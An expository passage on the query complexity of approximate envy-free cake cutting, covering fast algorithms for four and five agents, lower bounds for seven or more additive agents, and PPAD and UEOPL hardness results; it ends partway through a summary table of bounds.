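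So even sum-switching and alternating monotonicity together do not make the search fast. For four pieces, a 1/18-root is enough to apply Hall's theorem, but L is of order n/r, and an algorithm that uses no other property of f may need a number of evaluations proportional to n/r. A fast algorithm for four pieces has to use information about the cake that these conditions don't include, such as how much each agent values the pieces she does not choose.

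## Four and five agents: settle some pieces first, then balance the rest

The excess function records only which piece each agent chooses. The fast algorithms for four and five agents also query how much each agent values the other pieces, and use the answers to place cuts where an agent values two pieces equally. With the right ties, part of the assignment is certain at every division the search visits. These divisions form a curve or a surface instead of a three- or four-dimensional space, so there is much less to search.

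### Four agents: a path along one agent's ties

Brânzei and Nisan conjectured that four agents need on the order of 1/ε queries, even with additive values. Hollender and Rubinstein refuted this with an algorithm based on a new existence proof. The proof assumes that an interval always gains value when it grows. If an agent's values lack this property, we can mix in a small multiple of the interval's length to ensure it, which adds only a little envy.

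Agent 1 first divides the cake into four pieces that she values equally. If the other three agents have three different favourites, they take them, agent 1 takes the remaining piece, and nobody envies anyone. Otherwise some piece is a favourite of at least two of them. From here the cuts move continuously, and agent 1's value for her favourite pieces, α, keeps rising. Throughout the movement, at least one of two conditions holds:

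- Three-way tie: agent 1 has three equal favourites, and the fourth piece is a favourite of at least two other agents.
- Two-way tie: agent 1 has two equal favourites, and each of the other two pieces is a favourite of at least two other agents.

Hollender and Rubinstein call a division critical if it satisfies either condition. An agent may have several tied favourites, and each of them counts.

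In a three-way tie, the fourth piece, k, can shrink while the other three grow, until one of the last two agents who want k is about to prefer another piece. Suppose agents 2 and 3 want k, agent 3 is now indifferent between k and t, and agent 4 wants a piece t′ other than k. If t and t′ are different, agent 2 takes k, agent 3 takes t and agent 4 takes t′. Agent 1, who is content with any piece except k, takes the last one. If t and t′ are the same, k and t each have two takers, and the division is now a two-way tie.

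In a two-way tie, agent 1's two favourites grow at the expense of the other two pieces, k and k′. One of the other agents, say agent 4, stays indifferent between k and k′, while agent 2 wants k and agent 3 wants k′. As soon as one of these three likes a growing piece as much as her current favourite, she can take it. The other two take k and k′, agent 1 takes the last piece, and the division is envy-free. Alternatively, agent 1 may come to like k as much as her two favourites. Two agents still want k′ then, and the path continues as a three-way tie.

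One rule for the cuts covers both kinds of movement. For a pair of pieces k and k′, with k on the left, we fix agent 1's value for each of the other two pieces at α. The cuts can then move in only one way, enlarging one of k and k′ while shrinking the other. Agents 2, 3 and 4 each have a position at which they value k and k′ equally, and we choose the middle one. If agent 1 would then value k or k′ at more than α, we stop at the nearest position where she values it at exactly α. As α rises, each of the six pairs of pieces gives a continuous trail of divisions. A division is critical exactly when it lies on one of these trails and agents 2, 3 and 4 each have k or k′ as a favourite among all four pieces.

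The table gives an example in which each agent's value is spread evenly within each quarter of the cake.

| Agent | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At the equal division, agents 2, 3 and 4 all want piece 1, so piece 1 shrinks first.

| α | Cuts | Agent 1's favourites | Favourites of agents 2 and 3 | Agent 4's favourite |
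|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | all | 1 | 1 |
| 0.275 | 0.175, 0.45, 0.725 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 0.3125 | 0.15625, 0.375, 0.6875 | 3, 4 | all | 1 |

At α = 0.275, piece 2 is as good as piece 1 for agents 2 and 3, and the three-way tie becomes a two-way tie. Pieces 3 and 4 then grow until agents 2 and 3 like them too. Agent 1 takes piece 4, agent 2 piece 2, agent 3 piece 3 and agent 4 piece 1, and nobody envies anyone.

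### Why the path ends, and how to search along it

A critical division that is not envy-free always lies on a trail that stays critical for slightly larger α. In a two-way tie, none of the other agents can have a favourite outside k and k′, even a tied one, because that would already give an envy-free assignment. They therefore strictly prefer k or k′ to the growing pieces. In a three-way tie that is not also a two-way tie, at least two agents must strictly prefer k to everything else. In both cases, a small movement does not change these strict preferences.

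So the path can stop only at an envy-free division, and it cannot go on forever. Once α reaches the value agent 1 gives to each piece in an equal division of the cake into two, her two favourite pieces make up the whole cake. The other two pieces are empty and nobody wants them, so no division is critical at that α. The critical divisions form a closed set, so the path cannot approach a final division without reaching it. That last division is critical and the path cannot continue from it, so it is envy-free. The proof uses continuity and monotonicity but not Brouwer's theorem or Sperner's lemma.

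To follow the path quickly, Hollender and Rubinstein use binary search on α. They keep a lower value at which a critical division exists and a higher value at which none exists, and test the midpoint. This works even if the critical values of α do not form a single interval. From any critical division at the lower value, a path leads upwards to an envy-free division, and it cannot pass the higher value, where no division is critical. The envy-free division therefore lies between the two values. After the initial adjustment of the agents' values, with L = 1, the cuts on the path move by at most 6/ε³ times the change in α. So when the two values of α differ by at most ε⁴/12, the critical division at the lower value is within ε/2 of an envy-free division and has envy at most ε.

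To test one value of α, the algorithm looks at 22 candidate divisions. Four are for three-way ties, one for each choice of k, and 18 are for two-way ties, one for each pair of pieces and each agent who could be indifferent between them. For a two-way tie, suppose k is the first piece and k′ the third. Agent 1's value for the last piece fixes the third cut. For any trial position of the first cut, a bisection finds the second cut that makes piece 2 worth α to her. When the first cut moves right, so does the second, so piece 1 grows and piece 3 shrinks. A bisection over the first cut then finds where the chosen agent values pieces 1 and 3 equally.

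Each test runs one bisection inside another, so it takes O(log²(1/ε)) evaluation queries. The search tests O(log(1/ε)) values of α, for a total of O(log³(1/ε)) queries when values are monotone. If values are additive and cut queries are available, a single cut query finds a cut of given value. Each test then takes only O(log(1/ε)) queries, and the total is O(log²(1/ε)) without any Lipschitz constant. Mackenzie and Suzuki have since reduced this to O(log(1/ε)) with a technique they also use for five agents.

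### Five agents: secure two pieces

*Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) reports that every attempt to extend the four-agent path to five agents failed. Mackenzie and Suzuki keep a different part of the assignment secure. They name the five pieces, from left to right, L, P, U, M and R, and the four cuts between them x, c, b and d, so P runs from x to c.

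P and U are private, meaning that every division in the search has two agents ready to take them. L, M and R are public, and the search has to balance the demand for them. The terms "private" and "public" don't restrict which agent gets which piece.

Take the outer cuts x, b and d as given, and let f_i be agent i's value for her favourite public piece. She makes two marks between x and b:

- ℓ_i is the point at which the interval [x, ℓ_i] is worth f_i to her;
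- u_i is the point at which the interval [u_i, b] is worth f_i to her.

If c is at or to the right of ℓ_i, she likes P at least as much as any public piece. If c is at or to the left of u_i, the same is true of U. (A mark can fall outside the stretch from x to b if she cares little for that part of the cake, and the construction extends the values beyond the cake so that both marks always exist.)

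The search uses only divisions at which the second smallest of the five marks ℓ_i coincides with the second largest of the five marks u_i, and it puts c at this common point. Then at least two agents like P as much as any public piece, and at most one of them likes it strictly more. The same holds for U. Suppose the marks are as follows, so that c = 0.40:

| Agent | ℓ_i | u_i | Position at c = 0.40 |
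|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.36 | prefers P to every public piece |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | tied between P and a public piece |
| C | 0.44 | 0.43 | prefers U to every public piece |
| D | 0.45 | 0.40 | tied between U and a public piece |
| E | 0.46 | 0.34 | prefers a public piece |

A takes P and C takes U. Each of the others has a public piece among her overall favourites.

This works in general. If one agent strictly prefers P to every public piece and another strictly prefers U, each takes the piece she prefers. If one agent strictly prefers both to the public pieces, she takes the better one, and the other goes to a second agent who likes it as much as any public piece. If at most one of P and U is strictly preferred by anyone, the ties leave enough choice to find two different owners. Everyone who strictly prefers a private piece gets one, so each of the three remaining agents likes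 some public piece at least as much as either private piece. The smallest mark would not be enough, because the only agent willing to take P might also be the only one willing to take U. With the third smallest, two agents might strictly prefer P, and only one of them could have it.

### A square of divisions

The division has four cuts. The marks determine c, and requiring them to coincide removes one more degree of freedom, so we can use the remaining two, d and x, as parameters. Moving x to the right moves the marks ℓ_i to the right, and moving b to the right moves the marks u_i to the right. So for given x and d, at most one b makes the two order statistics coincide.

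The cut d runs from a lowest position d_0, where L and M are both empty, to 1, where R is empty. For each d above d_0, the cut x runs from 0, where L is empty, to a highest position a(d), where M is empty. With parameters s and t between 0 and 1, we set

d = d_0 + (1 − d_0)t and x = s · a(d).

Each point (s, t) of the square now stands for one division, except that all points on the bottom side stand for the same one. If all five agents value pieces by length, d_0 = 2/3 and the pieces have these lengths:

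| Point of the square | L | P | U | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom side | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| top right corner | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| top left corner | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (0.75, 0.4) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

In each of the first three rows, only one public piece is non-empty. That piece has to satisfy all three remaining agents, so demand is as unbalanced as it can be.

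Let D_L, D_M and D_R be the numbers of remaining agents who go to each public piece. They sum to 3, and the division is envy-free when each is 1. The excess demand

(D_L − 1, D_M − 1, D_R − 1)

has coordinates that sum to zero, so it is a vector in a plane. At the bottom of the square it is (−1, −1, 2). At the top right corner it is (2, −1, −1), and at the top left corner it is (−1, 2, −1).

As we go up the right side, M is empty, so the second coordinate stays at −1 while the vector moves from the first of these values to the second. Along the top, R is empty and the third coordinate stays at −1. Down the left side, L is empty and the first coordinate stays at −1. The vector may jump back and forth along each side, but it stays on one side of a line through the origin, so replacing its route with a straight segment doesn't change how often it goes round the origin. The three segments form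 a triangle with the origin inside, so the winding number of the boundary, which counts these turns, is 1 or −1, depending on how we orient the plane.

Much of this comes from the method for three groups. Igarashi and Meunier also balance the demand for three pieces by a search in the plane, and Deng and colleagues also keep the half of a region whose boundary index is not zero. In the three-group method, however, all the agents share three pieces and only their favourites matter, whereas here five agents need five different pieces. The new idea is to make two pieces assignable at every division and count only the remaining agents. This requires knowing the agents' values as well as their favourites, because the marks depend on how much more an agent likes one piece than another.

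### Few preference changes in each row

The search puts a fine grid on the square and halves the square horizontally. As in the search for three agents, the winding numbers of the two halves add up to that of the whole, so at least one is not zero, and the search continues in that half. Once the region is a strip one cell high, the search halves it vertically in the same way until a single cell remains. For additive values and ε = 1/1000, Mackenzie and Suzuki's grid has 2¹²⁵ steps along each side, but the search needs only 125 halvings in each direction.

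A row has too many grid points to ask about each one. But d is fixed within a row, and as x increases, L grows, M shrinks and R stays the same. Each agent's preference between any two public pieces therefore switches at most once. With three pairs of pieces and five agents, a row has at most 15 switches, which divide it into at most 16 stretches where nobody's ranking of the public pieces changes.

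The excess demand can still jump within a stretch, because the owners of P and U can change. To control this, Mackenzie and Suzuki let all five agents, including the two who take private pieces, vote for their favourite public piece. With five votes for three pieces, some piece k gets at most one vote. Every remaining agent who goes to k has voted for it, so D_k is at most 1 throughout the stretch, whoever owns the private pieces.

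That is almost enough to keep the vector on one side of a line through the origin, but D_k − 1 could be exactly zero. They therefore change the target for each public piece slightly, from 1 to

1 + (5/3 − N_k)/100,

where N_k is the number of votes for k. The corrections sum to zero, because there are five votes. A piece with one vote now has a target of 1 + 1/150, so even with one taker it falls short by 1/150. The vector stays strictly on one side of a line, and the whole stretch contributes no more than a straight segment between its two ends. They also measure the winding number round a point very close to the origin, which they choose so that no segment between two possible vectors passes through it. A row then requires the demand at no more than 47 grid points, two for each of 16 stretches and one for each of 15 points where somebody may be tied.

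The argument relies on there being five agents in two places. With two private pieces, exactly three public ones remain, so the vector stays in a plane. Five votes are also too few to give each public piece two votes. Six agents with three private pieces would still have three public ones, but their votes could split two, two and two.

For monotone values, a binary search finds each change of preference in a row by trying O(log(L/ε)) grid points, with O(log(L/ε)) evaluation queries at each point to find b and c. The full search checks O(log(L/ε)) rows, so it uses O(log³(L/ε)) queries in total. Mackenzie and Suzuki first replace the agents' values with nearby ones interpolated from a grid, so that they can compute the coinciding marks exactly, because an approximate solution could lose the ties that secure P and U.

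For additive values, the algorithm saves a logarithmic factor by not computing a full division for every trial. To find where an agent switches between L and M, it looks for a pair (x, b) at which the marks coincide and she values L and M equally. The pairs that satisfy the first condition form a rising curve, and those that satisfy the second form a falling one. The curves cross once and divide the plane into four regions, to the left of the crossing, to its right, above it and below it. A constant number of queries shows which region a trial pair lies in, and this rules out part of the range for x or for b. The two searches run side by side, so their lengths add instead of multiplying. Finding all the changes in a row takes O(log(1/ε)) queries, and so does finding the demand at any one grid point. With O(log(1/ε)) rows, the total is O(log²(1/ε)) queries, and no Lipschitz constant is needed.

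### The final matching

The search ends with one small cell whose boundary has a non-zero winding number. The reference point near the origin must then be a weighted average of the vectors at the cell's four corners. Otherwise, all four vectors would lie on one side of a line through that point, and the polygon they form could not go round it.

At each corner, an assignment sends one agent to P, one to U and the other three to public pieces. We average these four assignments with the same weights. In the resulting table, every row sums to 1, and so do the columns for P and U. Each of the columns for L, M and R sums to its average target plus a coordinate of the reference point. No target exceeds 61/60, and no coordinate of the reference point exceeds 1/1000, so these sums are less than 1.02.

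Now take any k agents, and let j be the number of pieces to which at least one of them goes at some corner. The rows of these agents sum to k, and all their entries lie in the j columns, of which at most three are public. Hence

k < j + 3 · 0.02 = j + 0.06.

Since k and j are whole numbers, k is at most j. This is Hall's condition, so each of the five agents can take a different piece that was an overall favourite of theirs at some corner.

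In a simple case, leaving out the small corrections, only two corners have positive weight, with 1/2 each. At the first, C and D both go to L and nobody goes to M. At the second, B and D both go to M and nobody goes to L. U belongs to B at the first corner and to C at the second. The average is:

| Agent | L | P | U | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
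| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One matching gives L to C, P to A, U to B, M to D and R to E. B and C each keep their piece from the first corner, and D keeps hers from the second. The algorithm doesn't need the weights, because it can try all 120 ways to assign five pieces to five agents until it finds one that uses only pairs from the corner assignments.

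This uses Hall's theorem in the same way as the argument for approximate roots, where a shortfall of less than one agent also made no difference. Between two corners of a cell, an agent's values for its own piece and for a competing piece each change by at most the variation within the cell, so its envy is at most twice that variation. A fine enough grid makes the envy less than ε.

### One logarithm for four additive agents

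With four agents, the same marks reduce the search to a curve. The pieces are L, P, U and R, and we set the marks by comparing the private pieces with the better of the two end pieces. Requiring the second smallest ℓ_i to equal the second largest u_i relates x to b. As we move along the curve, x and b both move right, so L grows, R shrinks, and each agent switches once from preferring R to preferring L. P and U always have owners, so the division can fail to be envy-free only if the two remaining agents both strictly prefer the same end piece.

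Mackenzie and Suzuki first test the divisions at the second and third of the four switching points, in order along the curve. If neither is envy-free, the two remaining agents compete for R at the second point and for L at the third. An envy-free division then lies somewhere between these points, but each trial point on the curve would require a separate search, and the total would again grow like log²(1/ε).

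They avoid this by splitting the agents into the two who switch first and the two who switch last. One explicit formula describes the outer cuts for which some middle cut makes L just barely acceptable to both agents in the first pair. A second formula does the same for R and the second pair. A search finds the outer cuts x* and b* that satisfy both formulas. A few comparisons then either produce a middle cut that makes the division envy-free or show that the point on the original curve with the same b* is envy-free.

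The method takes at most eight searches: four for the switching points, two for the ends of the range in which the formulas cross, one for the crossing and, if necessary, one for the final point on the curve. The searches run one after another rather than nested, so the total is O(log(1/ε)) queries. This growth rate is optimal, because Brânzei and Nisan's lower bound of the same order also holds for four agents.

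### Another route for five agents: one moving cut

At about the same time, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found a different algorithm for five monotone agents. It secures four pieces instead of two, and its outer search has to find only one cut, m. With m fixed, one piece grows to the right from 0, one to the left from m, one to the right from m and one to the left from 1. This leaves a gap between the first two pieces and another between the last two.

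The lengths must satisfy the same condition as in the theorem about a departing agent: whichever of the five agents leaves, the other four can share the four pieces without envying each other. The agents compare only the pieces, not the gaps. All four pieces can grow together and keep this property until one gap closes.

For each m, exactly one set of lengths does this, if values increase strictly with length. Suppose there were two, and let S be the set of pieces that are longer in the first solution than in the second. We can order the solutions so that S is not empty, and S cannot contain all four pieces because the two pieces beside a closed gap cannot both grow. In the second solution, at least |S| + 1 agents must have a favourite in S. Otherwise, if one of these agents left, too few would remain to take the pieces in S. In the first solution, the pieces in S are longer and the others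 are no longer than before, so all these agents strictly prefer some piece in S to every piece outside it. At most 4 − |S| agents are left for the other 4 − |S| pieces. If one of them leaves, somebody has to take a piece she does not want, which contradicts the condition.

The lengths therefore change continuously with m. At m = 0, the right gap is the whole cake and everyone prefers it to the empty pieces. At m = 1, it is empty. By the intermediate value theorem, at some m nobody strictly prefers the right gap, but at least one agent likes it as much as anything else. The right gap cannot be empty at this m, so the left gap must have closed. One such agent takes the right gap, and the other four take one piece each. If all agents value pieces by length, this happens at m = 0.4, where the four pieces and the right gap [0.6, 0.8] all have length 0.2.

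A direct search for the lengths would put four bisections inside the search for m and take O(log⁵(1/ε)) queries. Ties again reduce the number of queries. Consider the graph that joins each agent to all her favourites among the four pieces. If it fell into separate parts, each group of agents would need at least as many pieces as it has members, for a total of five, but there are only four. So the graph is connected, and the ties link every piece to every other.

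The algorithm tries each of the finitely many patterns of links. For a given pattern, a trial length for one piece determines the other three lengths, one after another, through the agents who are tied. If the pieces don't fit, the trial length was too large. This takes O(log²(1/ε)) queries for each m, and the search over m makes the total O(log³(1/ε)), the same as Mackenzie and Suzuki's bound for monotone values.

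Mackenzie and Suzuki directed OpenAI Codex and Anthropic Claude, which developed their proofs. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues obtained their algorithm from ChatGPT 6 Astra on 30 and 31 October 2026, then spent several weeks simplifying it.

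## Lower bounds: seven or more agents, and general preferences

The fast algorithms need monotone values and at most five agents. If values need not be monotone, no fast algorithm exists even for three agents. For seven or more agents, none exists even if values are additive. Each proof constructs the agents' preferences from a long path whose end is hard to find, and any division with little envy reveals that end.

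### Preferences that depend on the whole division

Deng and colleagues proved bounds for agents whose preferences are almost unrestricted. At every grid division, such an agent names a favourite non-empty piece, and her choices at different divisions need not be consistent. She may choose piece 1 when the cuts are at 0.30 and 0.60, but a different piece when the second cut moves to 0.61. These agents don't assign values to pieces, so ε is the distance between neighbouring grid divisions. The task is to find a cluster of neighbouring divisions at which the n agents choose n different pieces.

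For n ≥ 3, the best possible algorithm asks on the order of

(1/ε)^(n−2)

questions. Like their search for three monotone agents, it repeatedly cuts the region in two and uses the labels on the boundaries to decide which part to keep, but it has to ask about every grid point on those boundaries. They have one dimension less than the simplex of divisions, which gives the exponent n − 2, and they shrink so fast that the first few cuts account for most of the questions. For four agents and ε = 1/1000, the number of questions is on the order of a million, while the grid has about 168 million points.

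Deng and colleagues prove that no algorithm does better by giving all agents the same preferences. It then doesn't matter who owns a grid point, and the agents choose n different pieces around a cell exactly when its corners have n different labels. Finding such a cell is at least as hard as finding a fixed point of a general function, for which Chen and Deng had proved a lower bound of the same order.

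This proof is comparatively easy because the label of each division can be set separately. With seven agents and steps of 1/1000, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ divisions, and an agent with general preferences can answer each one independently. An agent with a value function v(a,b) has only about 500,000 intervals to value, and if her values are additive, about a thousand numbers determine all the others. An algorithm can ask for all of these values, so it needs at most on the order of (L/ε)² evaluation queries per agent, or 1/ε if values are additive. A lower bound of order (1/ε)^(n−2) therefore cannot hold for value functions when there are more than four agents.

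### The end of a line

Lower bounds on queries do not apply to an algorithm that receives the preferences as a computer program, because it can inspect the program as well as run it. Deng and colleagues prove that cake cutting with general preferences is PPAD-complete in this setting, so it is probably hard here too.

The class PPAD is based on the following problem. The vertices of a directed graph are all strings of, say, 100 bits. Every vertex has at most one successor and at most one predecessor, and two short programs compute them. One given vertex has a successor but no predecessor, so a line starts there. The task is to find another end of a line. One must exist, because the line from the given vertex can't return to an earlier vertex and must stop somewhere. But that line may contain up to 2^100 vertices, and nobody knows an algorithm that always finds another end in time polynomial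 in the number of bits.

PPAD consists of the search problems that translate into this one in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a game is another PPAD-complete problem.

Approximate cake cutting belongs to PPAD because the walk through Su's house follows such a line. The rooms are the vertices, and every door gets a direction if we always walk through it with label 1 on our left. To prove hardness, Deng and colleagues start from a square grid. A program colours its points with three colours, following a fixed pattern on the boundary, and finding a small square with all three colours is PPAD-complete. They place this grid inside the triangle of divisions into three pieces and let the colour of each point determine the piece that all three agents want there. An approximate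 solution for the cake then gives a three-coloured square, so the problem is already PPAD-complete for three agents.

### Values that can fall when a piece grows

It is harder to hide a line in value functions than in general preferences, but Hollender and Rubinstein showed that it can be done if the functions need not be monotone. For four agents who all have the same non-monotone value function, the number of queries needed grows like a power of 1/ε, and the problem is PPAD-complete.

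In their construction, the value of every interval is close to its length, so all four pieces must be about 1/4 long. Small corrections to the values encode a picture of the lines in a square. The first and last pieces must be almost equally long, and their common length gives the horizontal coordinate of a point in the square. The middle cut gives the vertical coordinate. Each point has two labels, each +1 or −1. Piece 2 is worth slightly more than piece 1 where the first label is +1 and slightly less where it is −1, and the second label does the same for pieces 3 and 4. Agents with identical values can avoid envy only if all pieces are worth the same, so both corrections must vanish. This requires both labels to change sign within one small cell, and Hollender and Rubinstein label the square so that this happens only at the ends of lines.

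Hollender and Rubinstein also prove that the number of bits four agents must send each other grows like a power of 1/ε, even if each agent knows her own value function completely. If the agents all knew that their functions were identical, each could compute a division without communicating, so the proof uses different functions. These correspond to different lists of possible edges, and an edge belongs to a line only if it is on every agent's list.

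With three agents there are only two cuts, and the method for four no longer works. Hollender, Maystre and Risse (2026), in *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves*, use two curves in a square instead. A red curve R runs from the bottom left corner to the top right corner, and a blue curve B runs from the top left corner to the bottom right corner. They must cross, but the crossing can be hard to find. The curves are scaled down so that, again, every interval is worth almost exactly its length, and the cuts c_1 and c_2 have to be close to 1/3 and 2/3. Near those positions, all three agents value the pieces like this:

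| Piece | Value |
|---|---|
| [0, c_1] | R_1(c_1) + R_2(c_1) |
| [c_1, c_2] | R_1(c_1) + B_2(c_2) |
| [c_2, 1] | B_1(c_2) + B_2(c_2) |

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the horizontal and vertical coordinates. If the first two pieces have the same value, R_2(c_1) = B_2(c_2). If the last two pieces have the same value, R_1(c_1) = B_1(c_2). An envy-free division therefore gives a point where the curves cross, and an approximate one gives a point where they nearly meet. The number of queries again grows like a power of 1/ε. For two agents, cut and choose with bisection is fast even if values are not monotone.

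### A hidden path and two curves

Mackenzie and Suzuki adapted the crossing curves to additive values. They prove that for every fixed n ≥ 7, every deterministic algorithm needs at least the order of

ε^(−1/3)

queries in the worst case. This holds even if the algorithm may ask both evaluation and cut queries, and even if all densities lie between two positive constants.

The proof starts with a guessing game. There are N layers with N vertices each, and a hidden path visits one vertex in each layer. We know the path's first vertex and must find its last. Probing a vertex reveals its predecessor and successor on the path, or that it is not on the path. Following the path takes N − 1 probes, and jumping ahead does not help, because an adversary can answer that any vertex we probe beyond the known part of the path is not on it. When we probe the last known vertex, the adversary picks its successor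 from the vertices of the next layer that we have not yet tried. After N − 2 probes, at least two vertices could still be the end of the path.

Mackenzie and Suzuki then turn the path into two curves that meet only at its end. Take N = 3 and suppose the path visits vertex 1 of layer 1, vertex 2 of layer 2 and vertex 3 of layer 3. The curves run on a grid of width 27, where each of the nine vertices owns three units of the horizontal axis. The vertices on the path own the stretches 0–3, 12–15 and 24–27. By default, the red curve runs at height 15 and the blue curve at height 12. Their routes have these corners:

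| Curve | Corners of the route |
|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0), (13, 0), (13, 14), (3, 14), (3, 15), (27, 15), (27, 27) |
| Blue | (0, 27), (0, 12), (12, 12), (12, 13), (2, 13), (2, 16), (25, 16), (25, 13), (15, 13), (15, 12), (27, 12), (27, 0) |

The red curve starts below the blue line and has to get above it. It goes up at 13, through the gap between 12 and 15 where the blue curve leaves its line to make a detour. The blue detour goes up at 2, before the red line begins, passes over the red line, and comes down at 25. If the path went on to a fourth layer, the red curve would make a detour between 24 and 27, and the blue curve would come down through that gap. But the path ends here, so the red curve stays on its line, and the two curves meet at (25, 15). If the path ended at vertex 1 or 2 of layer 3, they would meet at 19 or 22 instead.

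On longer paths, the detours alternate between the two curves. Each detour avoids a crossing only because the other curve makes a detour at the next vertex. Placing the gaps correctly requires knowing the path, but a single probe is enough to determine how a curve behaves near a given vertex, because the detour there depends only on the vertex's predecessor and successor.

### Seven additive valuations

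The values in the table for three agents can't be additive. An additive agent has only one number for each cut c, the value of the cake to the left of c, so moving c adds to the piece on one side exactly what it takes from the piece on the other. In that table, the first cut affects one piece through R_1 + R_2 and its neighbour through R_1 alone. Mackenzie and Suzuki encode both coordinates with additive values by spreading the coordinates over seven agents with different valuations.

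They divide the cake into seven equal slots and arrange the agents in a cycle. Each agent places a bonus value on the centres of two slots, her own and the next agent's. These bonuses are small enough compared with the length of a slot that, in every division with little envy, the seven pieces have nearly equal length and the cuts lie near the slot boundaries. But they are large enough that each agent must get one of her two slots. If one agent takes the next agent's slot, that agent must take the slot after it, and so on round the cycle. So either every agent gets her own slot or every agent gets the next one.

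In both cases, every agent is almost indifferent between her two slots. Each slot has a number that depends on the cuts, and an agent's value for her own slot minus her value for the next one equals the difference between the two slots' numbers. These seven differences sum to zero around the cycle. If everyone has her own slot, low envy means no difference is much below zero, so none is much above zero either. If everyone has the next slot, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

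Nearly equal prices determine all six cuts. The second and fifth cuts encode times on the curves. Let s and t be their distances from the slot boundaries, in suitable units, and let S and T be these numbers cut off at 0 and 1. Mackenzie and Suzuki choose the valuations near these two boundaries so that, up to an error of order ε, equal prices imply

s − S = δ(B_1(T) − R_1(S)),

t − T = δ(B_2(T) − R_2(S)),

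where δ is a small positive number. If s lies between 0 and 1, then s = S and the first coordinates of R(S) and B(T) almost agree. If s is negative, then S = 0 and the red curve is at its start, where R_1 = 0. The left side of the first equation is then negative, but the right side can't be, so both are almost zero and the first coordinates still almost agree. The same reasoning covers s > 1 and the second equation. Every division with little envy therefore gives times at which the curves nearly meet. Grid edges that do not touch are at least one grid unit apart, so a close enough near-meeting reveals the exact meeting point, and with it the end of the path.

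The factor δ keeps the values additive and positive. A curve runs back and forth, but the value of the cake to the left of a cut must always rise as the cut moves right, so the curve can add only a small ripple to a steady increase. The faster the curve moves, the smaller the ripple has to be. The curves take up to 24N grid steps for each of N² vertices, a total of order N³, so an algorithm can locate the meeting point only if ε is at most of order 1/N³. Finding the end of the path takes N − 1 probes, and N is of order ε^(−1/3), which gives the exponent −1/3.

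### Why an exact answer reveals so little

The answer to a query is an exact real number, whose digits could encode the whole path. To rule this out, Mackenzie and Suzuki show that a player in the guessing game can compute the answer to each query from a constant number of probes.

An evaluation query takes at most two probes, one for each endpoint of the interval. The value of the cake to the left of a point depends on at most one curve at one time, and one probe reveals where that curve is.

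A cut query instead specifies a value and asks for the point where the cake reaches it, so we don't know in advance which part of the curve matters. We first use a probe to find the first detour, then approximate the curve by its default route with only that detour included. The other detours are short compared with the whole route, because a vertex's predecessor and successor lie in neighbouring layers. This approximation is therefore close to the true values and confines the exact answer to a short interval. The curve passes at most two unknown vertices in that interval, so we probe them and compute the answer exactly.

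So if an algorithm could find an ε-envy-free division with Q queries, we could find the end of the path with a constant multiple of Q probes, and Q must therefore be at least of order N. For more than seven agents, Mackenzie and Suzuki split one of the slots that does not touch either of the two special cuts, and the rest of the argument stays the same. The bound also holds for the expected number of queries of a randomised algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 2/3.

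The constants in the proof are so large that even the path with three layers requires ε below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The theorem therefore rules out a polylogarithmic bound as ε shrinks, but it does not show that seven agents need many queries at an accuracy of 1/1000.

### When the algorithm can read the valuations

If the valuations are given as programs, Mackenzie and Suzuki show that the problem is UEOPL-hard for every fixed number of agents from seven up, even for additive values. UEOPL stands for Unique End of Potential Line and is a subclass of PPAD. As in PPAD's defining problem, the task is to find the end of a line, but an additional program gives each vertex a number, its potential, which rises with every step. There should be only one line, and evidence of a second one also counts as a solution. The class contains several problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm has been found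 in decades, such as simple stochastic games, and a polynomial-time algorithm for seven agents would solve all of them in polynomial time.

A rising potential does not by itself make the end of a path easy to find. The path in Hollender and Rubinstein's algorithm for four agents also has a rising potential, which is agent 1's value α for her favourite pieces. Binary search works on that path because the algorithm can find a critical division for any given α, if one exists. In UEOPL, we can compute the potential of a given vertex, but we have no quick way to find a vertex with a given potential.

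Hollender, Maystre and Risse proved that finding a crossing of two curves is UEOPL-hard, which implies that cake cutting is UEOPL-hard for three agents with identical non-monotone values. Mackenzie and Suzuki extend this hardness to seven agents with additive valuations, using the same valuations as in their query bound.

They prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for thirteen or more agents. They encode a three-coloured grid like the one Deng and colleagues used, rather than curves, and translate each colour into a direction of movement. Two cuts store the coordinates of a point in the grid, two more select rows, and another three give the directions at nearby points. At least two of these three directions are always reliable. A division has little envy only if following the three directions would hardly move the point, which happens only near a small square with all three colours. For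 seven to twelve agents, the problem lies in PPAD and is UEOPL-hard, but its exact complexity is open.

These results depend on programs that can describe valuations with exponentially many changes of density. If the input instead lists every stretch of constant density, finding an exact solution takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui proved that the problem is still hard with such lists when the number of agents is part of the input. Mackenzie and Suzuki report that the approximate problem is then PPAD-complete even if all densities take one of two values and each agent's density has at most six breakpoints. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out that this proof uses a growing number of agents, so it does not show hardness for any fixed number. The proof also contains the idea of comparing slots round a cycle, which Mackenzie and Suzuki developed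 for their own constructions.

### The bounds for each number of agents

The table shows how the number of queries grows as ε shrinks, for a fixed number of agents. The last column is for monotone values with a known Lipschitz constant and allows only evaluation queries.

| Agents | Additive values, upper bound | Additive values, lower bound | Monotone values, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 queries, no envy | – | log(1/ε) |
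| 3 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | log²(1/ε) |
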